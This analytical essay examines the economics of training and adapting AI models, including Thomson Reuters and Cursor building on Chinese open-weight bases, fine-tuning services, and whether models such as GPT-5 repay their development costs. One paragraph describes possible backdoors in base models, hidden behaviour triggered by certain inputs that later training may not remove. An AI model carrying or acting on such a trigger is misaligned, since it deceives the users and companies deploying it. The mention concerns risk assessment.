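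So far, Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the inference (the computation involved in answering requests) in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. Thomson mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as contracts in a merger. Hron said CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The company plans to increase Thomson's share, but for now it uses the model to save money on high-volume work and relies on frontier developers' models for the rest.

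### Cursor

Cursor makes a programming tool that can run several companies' models. In March 2026 it introduced its own model, Composer 2, built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights (32 billion active) from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools.

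| Test, in Cursor's setup | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and the other two are public tests. Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench but only 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which involves fixing bugs in public projects. Kimi scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Moonshot's own setup, almost the same as Composer 2. Some of the large gain on CursorBench must come from learning to work with Cursor's tools and its users' short, vague requests. This new skill is valuable to Cursor, but it is little evidence that the base model became stronger in general.

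The report also describes an experiment on whether continued pretraining is worthwhile when reinforcement learning follows it. The researchers took a smaller Qwen model, continued its pretraining with three amounts of compute, and put each version through the same reinforcement learning. Versions with lower loss on Cursor's code ended with higher rewards. Three versions of one small model are not much evidence, but the result fits the view that a better base model still helps after heavy post-training.

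During Composer 2's training, its average score rose, and so did the share of tasks it solved at least once in several attempts. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally, but in that case the share should have stayed flat.

Cursor built its next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). It trained the model on 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as the previous version, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7% to 79.8%, so the old base still had room to improve. On a newer version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 cost less than a dollar per task, while rivals with similar scores cost up to eleven dollars, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

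Cursor, however, attributed 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 to its own further training. If the other 15% is what Moonshot used to train Kimi, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute to change the model as Moonshot used to make it. Very few companies that fine-tune an open-weight model train it on this scale.

With those proportions, keeping the old base saves little compute. By the earlier break-even rule, starting over takes less compute once new methods make training about 1.18 times as efficient (1/0.85). If efficiency improves sixfold a year and half of the gain is unavailable to old weights, new methods reach that point in a little over two months.

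Cursor started over with a much larger model. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training the new model from random weights with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using ten times as much compute. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, one of Cursor's founders later put the compute at ten to twenty times as much and said the model was about as large as Claude Opus and GPT. The need for a larger model was probably an important reason for starting over. The Composer 2 team thought their model was likely smaller than proprietary models of similar ability, and enlarging an existing model works poorly beyond about twice its original size.

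Few companies could copy this, because Cursor got the chips by joining a company that owned them. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) named the computing power to build stronger, cheaper models as a main benefit. In *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, Moon (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. It isn't clear whether Grok 4.5 is the from-scratch model Cursor had announced.

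### Smaller projects and rented fine-tuning

Most companies that adapt models spend far less than Cursor. Lorica describes how Cisco, the network equipment company, continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of text about computer security, then used the model in its own security products. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a model of that size on 5 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That would cost a few hundred dollars at the lower of the earlier rates and under $2,000 at the higher one. Collecting and cleaning the text would cost far more. A small model is also cheap to run, which matters for a product that has to read security alerts constantly.

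Reddit used Nova Forge, an Amazon service that costs $100,000 a year. It gives customers copies of Amazon's Nova models from different stages of training, along with the systems to train them further. The earlier copies could be an advantage, given the evidence that a model learns new text better if its learning rate has not yet come down. Reddit used its version for moderation and reports that the model missed fewer threats and replaced several separate models. Reddit did not need a large infrastructure team of its own, but it still depends on Amazon.

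OpenAI is leaving this market by closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which lets customers upload examples and train their own version of a GPT model. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed the platform to organizations that had never used it. On 2 July, it closed the platform to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

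Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both shut down on 14 January 2027, so a company that fine-tuned one of them on the last possible day could use the result for eight days. The company would keep its training examples but have no weights to take elsewhere.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

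That argument is believable for customers who wanted to teach a particular format, since a model that follows instructions well can pick one up from the prompt. It is weaker for knowledge that a prompt can't convey, such as the private programming language that C3 AI trained its model on. OpenAI also has its own reasons to prefer prompting, because supporting thousands of customized old models is a nuisance and customers without one can move to its latest model more easily.

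Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon of Claude, when Sawers wrote in May 2026. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, described the same change slightly differently. In Voss's view, a few companies such as Cursor are training models more than ever, while everyone else has moved on to improving prompts, tools and tests. The cases here fit that description quite well.

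### Building a specialist from scratch

The best-known attempt to build a specialist model from scratch is BloombergGPT, which the financial information company Bloomberg described in March 2023. Bloomberg trained the model, which had 50 billion weights, on 569 billion tokens, about half from financial documents and half from general text. On financial tests it beat the open models of similar size that Bloomberg compared it with.

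GPT-4 came out in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), found that GPT-4, with no special financial training, did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial tests where they could compare the two. GPT-4 was a much larger model trained with far more compute, and that mattered more than Bloomberg's private data. Bloomberg couldn't simply move its work to a better base model, because its financial knowledge was in weights it had trained itself. Thomson Reuters has avoided this problem by changing its base model every few months.

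BloombergGPT's training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, which would now cost between $250,000 and $1.3 million in rented chips. That is about the same as Thomson's final run. A company like Thomson Reuters could therefore afford the chips to train a new model from scratch, but a model trained on that budget would be much worse than Qwen.

Better methods could change this. In September 2026, the AI startup Magic announced a pretraining recipe that it calls more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes one run that cost about $0.5 million and another, with ten times the compute, that cost about $4 million. Magic compared them with other models in bits per byte, a version of loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Lower is better:

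| Text kept out of training | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, $0.5 million | Magic, $4 million | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Worked mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

The last column shows Magic's estimate of how much less compute its recipe needs to reach DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss. Magic estimates that matching its larger model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million.

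These are very large savings. Magic puts its advantage over Kimi K2 at 31 times on code. It says the evidence suggests gains over Kimi K2 of only 2.5 times for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, two recent models from much bigger developers. To make the comparison fair, Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data and had an outside company check the rival models' results. But Magic chose the tests, and Kimi K3 wrote the worked mathematics solutions, which would give an advantage in mathematics to a model trained on similar AI-written reasoning.

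Magic also chose its training text to make the model good at code and AI research, and gave low priority to subjects like local news and facts about well-known people. A model can do well on the three tests above and still be a poor starting point for a news or legal product. Magic also compared only the loss of base models, not finished assistants.

The dollar figures cover only the two runs. Magic has worked on its current approach since late 2024, when its first attempts to train larger models kept failing. It attributes the eventual gain to tens of changes to the design, the training method and the data. As at Thomson Reuters, the research must have cost many times as much as the runs themselves. Mirendil, another AI startup, reported in 2026 that it had trained a new base model for under $10 million in compute, but that figure may also leave out the research that preceded the run.

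Even if Magic's claim is right and any company could use its recipe, Thomson Reuters would have little reason to start over to save compute. If Qwen trained on 15 trillion tokens and the company adds 200 billion, training from scratch would have to be 76 times as efficient to break even. Qwen probably trained on more than 15 trillion, which would raise the threshold. For a company planning to add 5 trillion tokens to the same model, the threshold is 4, which Magic's recipe would easily exceed. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* quotes Jonathan Schwarz, the head of AI research at Thomson Reuters, as saying that a billion dollars spent on training from scratch "might just produce something that is competitive". If Magic is even roughly right, that estimate is far too high for the base model.

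### Reasons to start over besides compute

In 2026, most companies that adapt open-weight models start from Chinese ones. They include Thomson Reuters, Cursor and Harvey, which adapted its first model from Kimi K3. These companies can keep the weights they have downloaded, but they could lose access to the next version or have to pay for it. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge its biggest users. It also reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of training on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities, and has called for US restrictions on Chinese labs.

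US Senator Tom Cotton has raised a different concern about American companies that use these models, naming Cursor and Airbnb. He warns that the models might contain backdoors, hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors, since they may not show up in any test the company runs. Chen, Parker and colleagues cite early research in which some properties from pretraining survived later training, and they acknowledge that Thomson Reuters had no control over the data used to train Qwen.

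They answer that each new Thomson can start from the last one, so the link to Qwen will matter less over time. That would reduce the company's dependence on Alibaba, but the company would also give up the free improvements that come from switching to a newer base. Over several years, the old design would become a disadvantage, and so would the heavily trained weights, which learn more slowly.

Depending on American suppliers has risks as well. In August 2026, the month SpaceX completed its purchase, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It reversed that decision in December and made a new deal covering the product, now renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). A company with a good model of its own is in a much better position during such a dispute, even if it would prefer to keep offering its rival's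 models.

Licences can also limit what a company does with published weights. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. When outsiders noticed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi, Moonshot said Cursor was using it under an authorized commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Thomson Reuters released a small version of Thomson for academic and non-commercial use only, so a competitor can study it but can't build a product on it.

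Some governments want models built without foreign weights. South Korea runs a competition to develop national AI models and requires entrants to train them from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose model used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that this was a standard, replaceable part and that the core of the model was its own. The dispute shows how hard it is to define "from scratch" for a model with several components.

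Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company is then legally required to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but only for the changes it made. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

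The rule treats Thomson and Cursor very differently. If Qwen3.5 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 50 times what Thomson's continued pretraining needed. Under the fallback limit, the continued pretraining alone would use more than half of the allowance, and the later stages could easily take Thomson over it. Composer 2.5, with nearly six times the compute of its base, would be far over the limit, so under the rule Cursor had in effect built a new model before it started one from random weights.

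## Whether a model earns back what it cost to develop

Thomson Reuters and Cursor built on models that Alibaba and Moonshot had paid to train. A frontier developer pays for its own base models and the research behind them, and it has to earn that money back before customers move to a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lost money while their sales multiplied. Each model may cost more than it brings in, or it may make a profit that the company immediately spends on a bigger model.

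### Treating each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the models can be profitable. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example he gave to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the company spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and during 2025 it spends $10 billion on the one after that. The last row of the table extends the example by a year and assumes that training costs have stopped growing:

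| Year | Revenue from the current model | Spending on the next model | Company's result | Current model's own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million | none |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | +$100 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |

Suppose that every model earns m times what it cost to develop, and that every model costs g times as much as the one before. If the current model cost C, the company's result for the year is

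(m − g) × C

In the example, m is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses money even though every model earns twice what it cost to develop. If m were 0.5, so that each model earned back only half its cost, the loss in 2024 would be $950 million instead of $800 million. Because the two losses are so similar, annual losses are poor evidence of whether the models pay for themselves. Finding out requires an estimate of m.

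The cost of running a model for customers can determine whether it earns back its development cost. Amodei leaves this cost out of his example and suggests that including it would not fundamentally change the picture. But if serving customers takes 70 cents of every dollar of revenue, the 2023 model makes a gross profit of $60 million on an investment of $100 million, and m is 0.6. When revenue is twice the development cost, the gross margin has to be above 50% for the model to pay for itself.

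He describes two ways the growth could end. Models might reach a size limit, and the business would then be large and very profitable, as in the last row. Or models might stop improving, leaving the company with one very expensive model that earns nothing extra. It would take that loss once and return to its earlier size. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* objects that competitors could reduce these returns before either happens. If a free open-weight model matches the $10 billion model after six months, customers have little reason to keep paying enough for the company to earn twice what the model cost.

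### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, tried to measure this for GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish costs for individual models, so they counted everything the company sold between 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 11 December, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. The original version, from January 2026, had a gross margin of about 48%, and people still quote it. In March the researchers raised their estimate of serving costs after receiving new information, which brought the margin down to about 30%. These are the revised estimates:

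| GPT-5's period as the main model | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Computing to serve paying and free users | $4.3 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.8 billion |
| Staff outside research | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research | −$0.1 billion |
| Research in the four months before launch | about $5 billion |

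Sevilla and colleagues round gross profit up to $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10 months to earn back $5 billion, but it had only four. Its m was about 0.4, well below Amodei's 2. Measured by operating profit, it would never have earned back anything, because running costs used up all the revenue. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues leave that out because they treat it as a division of the proceeds rather than a cost of running models.

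Some of these figures are much more certain than others. The revenue figure is based on monthly sales of just over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion in December. To estimate serving costs, the researchers started from a reported margin of 33% for all of 2025 and assumed that costs rose and fell with revenue. The margin given for GPT-5 is therefore OpenAI's average for the year, and it can't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper to run than earlier models. The 90% range is 25% to 45% for the gross margin and −30% to 10% for the operating margin before research.

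Free users explain much of the low margin. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion serving paying customers and around $4 billion serving free users. Counting only the paying customers, its margin would have been about 66%, which is normal for a software company. Free use is partly a form of advertising. In early 2026 OpenAI also began showing ads to some free users, so the margin could improve without any change to the models.

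The research figure involves the most guesswork. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing and $4.6 billion on staff. They count only the spending between the release of o3 on 16 April and the release of GPT-5, which they put at 35% of the year's total. This looks slightly too high, because the period covers 31% of the year and falls mostly in the first half, when spending was lower. Their assumed growth rate gives about 29%, or $4.3 billion. That shortens the payback time to roughly nine months, still more than twice as long as GPT-5 lasted.

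Other accounting choices would raise or lower the estimated return. The study leaves out earlier work on o1 and o3, which surely helped to produce GPT-5, but includes some research that will also help GPT-5's successors. OpenAI would have kept some of its $6.1 billion in sales without GPT-5, because people would have kept paying for o3 and GPT-4o for a while, so the return on GPT-5's research is only the revenue the model added or saved. That amount could have been large, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months and would have drawn more customers away from an older model.

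### Spreading the cost over later versions

If GPT-5.2 and its successors reused GPT-5's base model and research, it makes little sense to charge the full $5 billion to GPT-5's first four months. Sevilla and colleagues ended the count after those months, in December, because GPT-5.2 has a later knowledge cutoff and, according to OpenAI, a new architecture. But the prediction losses OpenAI has published show base models of about equal strength up to GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 may share GPT-5's base.

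The study also estimates the result if GPT-5.2 is counted as part of the same product. In its first three months as the main model, GPT-5.2 added about $2 billion of gross profit. It probably also took at least two more months of research, at $1 billion or more a month. The combined total is $4 billion of gross profit against $7 billion of research, which is better than before but still a loss.

A longer series can do better, because OpenAI's sales kept growing. Its annual run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If growth was steady between those two points, revenue over the twelve months would be about $24 billion, and gross profit at a 30% margin would be $7.2 billion.

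Whether that is enough depends on what the later versions cost. One possible assumption is that GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.6 reused everything and needed no further research. Another is that each of the five took $2 billion of new research, as GPT-5.2 may have done:

| What counts as the product | Gross profit | Research | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, four months | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
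| With GPT-5.2, seven months | $4 billion | $7 billion | 57% |
| Twelve months, later versions free | $7.2 billion | $5 billion | 144% |
| Twelve months, later versions at $2 billion each | $7.2 billion | $15 billion | 48% |

If updates cost nothing, the series earns back the cost of its research after nine or ten months and then makes a profit. At $2 billion per update, it recovers less than half. The series breaks even at $440 million per update, a little over a fifth of the estimate for GPT-5.2. If the gross margin rose to 40%, OpenAI could afford to spend about $900 million on each update.

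Free updates are unrealistic, since even a small refresh needs new post-training and testing. The bases also improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, so OpenAI must have paid for more pretraining, new methods or both. But the $2 billion figure is simply two months of the company's research spending, and some of that money was probably already going towards GPT-6. The objection is a good one, but it means GPT-5 earned back its development cost only if updates cost far less than the research OpenAI was doing at the time.

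### Where the computing goes

How much a developer gains by keeping its old weights depends on how much of its spending goes to the final pretraining run. The table combines Sevilla and colleagues' figures for OpenAI with Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three other developers. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, while the Anthropic and OpenAI figures rely heavily on press reports. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of the computing used to serve customers.

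| | Revenue | Research computing | Serving computing | Research computing per dollar of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | $1.90 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.30 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $9.50 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $10.20 |

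All four companies spent more on research computing than they made in gross profit, and the two small ones spent about ten times their gross profit. A developer has to do most of its research however many customers it gets, so its size greatly affects whether it can earn back what it spends.

Final training runs take a small part of this money. Denain and Wu's range of 10% to 23% of research computing would put OpenAI's spending on them at $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion in 2025. That would be 5% to 11% of its total computing spending, with about 40% going to experiments and other research and just over half to serving users.

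The same range implies that GPT-5's final runs cost roughly $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion of its $5 billion in research, assuming that computing made up the usual share. Skipping those runs would have shortened OpenAI's payback time from ten months to about nine. Reusing old weights can therefore save 98% of a pretraining run and still make little difference to the company's finances. To make a larger difference, it would also have to reduce the experiments or keep the model in service for longer.

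Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing, among other things. Anthropic's own published figures show that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research computing and research done by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Those categories do not separate final runs from experiments. But a run at Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's models would cost at most $740 million at the earlier rates, and Anthropic spent enough on computing from July to September to pay for thirteen such runs.

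### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the revenue and operating results. The computing figures come from a profile of Anthropic by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The split between the first two quarters is partly calculated from half-year totals.

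| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its return to a loss, which was $567 million. It bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and it took a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Either could account for the whole loss. The donation charge is more than three times as large as the loss, and the extra spending on computing would cover it if the short-term contracts cost 13% more than long-term ones. If they cost 50% more, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra to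 get the chips at short notice.

This cost comes from growing faster than planned, and little can be inferred from it about the models. The company expects to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. That margin excludes the donations and also staff pay in shares, which is a real cost to shareholders. Nolan also notes that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so competition is already having some effect.

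The headline losses are much larger but almost irrelevant here. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion in the third quarter, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains the first-half loss of $80 billion in the same way. The notes convert into Anthropic's shares, so they rose in value as the company did. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

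Anthropic doesn't publish profits by model, but its accounts allow a rough version of Amodei's test. By Epoch AI's estimate, everything it spent in 2025 apart from serving customers came to $7.0 billion. Treat all of that as the cost of developing the models it sold in 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was $33.2 billion, computing cost $18.8 billion and all other operating expenses came to about $15.7 billion. Suppose half of those other expenses went on selling and running the service and the rest on research:

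| Share of 2026 computing used to serve customers | Earnings in nine months before research | Multiple of 2025 development spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $6.6 billion | 0.9 |
| 40%, as in 2025 | $17.9 billion | 2.6 |

The top row is an extreme case, because Anthropic certainly used a lot of computing for research. Even that case comes close to breaking even within nine months. The bottom row exceeds Amodei's ratio of 2. The test is generous in one respect, because Anthropic developed some of the models it sold in 2026 during that same year, so newer research deserves part of the credit.

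OpenAI looks weaker on the same test. Its run rates imply revenue of about $36 billion for 2026. At a 30% gross margin, that would yield $11 billion of gross profit, about 0.7 times the $15 billion it spent on research in 2025, before counting marketing or staff. The margin would have to reach 42% for one year of sales to cover the previous year's research spending.

### Training as an expense or an asset

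When a company builds a factory, it records the factory as an asset and deducts part of the price from its profit each year of the factory's expected life. But US accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research and development costs at once, with exceptions for some software, because nobody knows in advance whether the research will earn anything. Anthropic's computing expense covers more than serving customers, as Sacra notes, so at least part of the cost of developing models reduces the company's profit immediately.

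Amodei's way of counting would treat a model more like the factory. In his example, the company's result comes from deducting training costs at once, while the model's own result would come from recording each model as an asset and deducting its cost over the year it was in service. The choice of method doesn't change how much cash the company spends or receives.

The answer then depends heavily on how long the company expects the model to last. Here is GPT-5 with $5 billion of research, $2 billion of gross profit over four months, and several expected lifetimes:

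| Treatment of the $5 billion | Deducted during the four months | Profit for the four months | Still to deduct when GPT-5.2 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducted before launch | none | +$2.0 billion | none |
| Asset lasting 4 months | $5.0 billion | −$3.0 billion | none |
| Asset lasting 12 months | $1.7 billion | +$0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Asset lasting 24 months | $0.8 billion | +$1.2 billion | $4.2 billion |

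A company that spread the development cost over 24 months would report a healthy profit at first, then a $4.2 billion loss if the model was worthless once replaced. If later versions reuse the model, 12 months may be a better estimate of its useful life than four. Companies usually deduct the whole cost at once, which avoids this guess but makes a growing company look less profitable than it would be if its models lasted as long as it hoped.

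For Anthropic, the choice could turn a loss into a profit. Suppose 60% of its computing goes on research, as in 2025, and it spread each quarter's research computing evenly over that quarter and the next three. In the third quarter it would deduct about $3.2 billion instead of $5.9 billion, and its operating loss of $0.6 billion would become a profit of about $2.2 billion. Most of the difference arises because its research spending is growing. If the company spent the same amount on research every quarter, both methods would eventually give the same profit.

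### How much of the loss is growth

Defenders of these companies usually say they lose money because they are expanding their computing so quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

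With growth like that, good models aren't enough to make the company profitable. If there are L years between spending money on a model and earning it back, and spending grows by a factor of g each year, the company breaks even only when

m ≥ g^L

If development spending grows fourfold a year and revenue arrives a year after the spending, each model has to earn four times its cost for the company to break even. If revenue arrives after six months, each model has to earn twice its cost. A company whose models all earned 1.5 times their cost would lose money either way, but would become profitable soon after it stopped increasing its spending, if customers stayed.

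Over nine months, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, which is close to break-even, even as its computing bill nearly tripled between the first quarter and the third. It could hardly have managed that if its models were failing to cover their costs.

Growth explains only part of OpenAI's losses. The estimates of m above are 0.4 for GPT-5 alone and 0.7 for a year of sales, and a company with m below 1 loses money even if its spending stays flat. But those estimates assume a 30% margin and a short life for each model, and OpenAI's revenue is rising fast. At the same margin, revenue of $50 billion a year would cover research spending at the 2025 level of $15 billion. OpenAI's revenue run rate passed $40 billion in August 2026, although its research spending had probably risen well above the 2025 level by then.

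The defense also assumes that a company can stop expanding when it wants to. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, just over four times the third quarter's revenue. About $447.5 billion is due before 2031. If models stopped improving, or customers moved to cheaper ones, Anthropic could cancel its next training run, but it would still owe most of that money.

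## What it would cost a developer only to keep its models current

A developer could cut its research spending sharply if it stopped trying to build better models and only kept its existing ones up to date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that this would be lucrative. "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," he told reporters in August 2025, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He added that OpenAI would always be training its next model. In another interview, reported by Search Engine Journal, he said only that OpenAI would become profitable much earlier if it increased its training budget less aggressively.

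Altman's "very profitable" was probably an exaggeration. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI only about broke even during GPT-5's four months, before research costs. Anthropic's 2026 accounts fit the description better.

### Could developers stop?

On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pier25 asked whether AI companies could ever stop training. Another user, danaris, replied that any one company could stop tomorrow and make good money until its models visibly fell behind, and then it would probably collapse. But danaris thought the industry could never stop, because models have to learn about new events, programming languages and techniques. Without training, coding assistants would also give wrong answers about software that had changed since their training data ended, and those errors would be harder to spot than complete ignorance of a new language.

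In another thread, the user senko answered a similar question from yalogin by saying that companies train new models because their methods and data keep improving. New facts are not the main reason, senko said, because web search supplies them more reliably. In the first thread, naravara blamed competition, and expected developers to slow down and work on cheaper ways to run their models if money became scarce. pier25 objected that Google would carry on regardless.

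These are only forum comments, but the experiments described earlier help to judge them. senko is mostly right about facts, since web search greatly improved models' answers about recent events. danaris has a better case on software, because even exact documentation didn't help DeepSeek-V3 much with an unfamiliar library.

Customers also seem willing to accept models with outdated knowledge. GPT-5's training data ended almost a year before its release, as a user in the second thread pointed out, yet OpenAI's sales kept growing.

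Competition is a much stronger reason to keep spending. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share filing describes a business plan that depends on AI speeding up the company's own AI research, and warns that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company that believes this will spend on more than keeping its models current.

### Estimating a year of upkeep

A developer might train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, then update it once a year with a trillion tokens of new text. By the 6 × N × D rule, each update takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^12), which costs $1.7 million at the lower of the two rates from the first cost example and $8.9 million at the higher rate.

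Developers don't publish the other costs of an update, so the rest of the estimate uses a low and a high assumption for each:

| | Low assumption | Cost | High assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 1 trillion tokens | $1.7 million | 1 trillion tokens | $8.9 million |
| Replay | 5% of the training mix | $0.1 million | 50% of the training mix | $8.9 million |
| Synthetic rewriting | 1 billion tokens, expanded 21 times | $0.05 million | 1 billion tokens, expanded 350 times | $17 million |
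| Post-training | Repeat a fifth of it | $2.5 million | Repeat all of it | $267 million |
| Failed runs | 10% of the costs above | $0.4 million | 100% of the costs above | $301 million |
| Testing | A guess | $2 million | A guess | $20 million |
| Staff | 50 people, without shares | $22 million | 500 people, with shares | $1.07 billion |
| Total | | $28 million | | $1.7 billion |

The developer has a model rewrite only a thousandth of the new text, because rewriting all of it would cost far more than the rest of the training. The low figure is the cost if a cheap model writes the synthetic text and the developer trains on it once. The high figure is the cost if an expensive model writes it and the developer trains on it twice.

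The low case assumes that post-training originally took 20% of the model's total compute and that the developer can carry most of that work over to the updated weights. The high case assumes that post-training took half and that none of it carries over.

Staff costs are based on OpenAI's pay. Sevilla and colleagues use visa filings to estimate an average base salary of $310,000, then add 40% for benefits, for a total of $434,000. OpenAI also gave employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, or about $1.7 million each if it had 3,500 employees.

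The total depends most on staff, who account for about three quarters of the low estimate and nearly two thirds of the high one. Post-training has the next largest effect. If the developer updated the model four times a year and had to repeat all of the post-training each time, the high estimate would double to about $3.4 billion, even if the amount of new text stayed the same.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A year of upkeep would cost between 0.3% and 17% of that quarterly figure. The company also spent $1.7 billion on staff that quarter, including $1.1 billion in shares, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If it spent at that rate for a year, the 500 people in the high estimate would account for about 16% of its staff costs.

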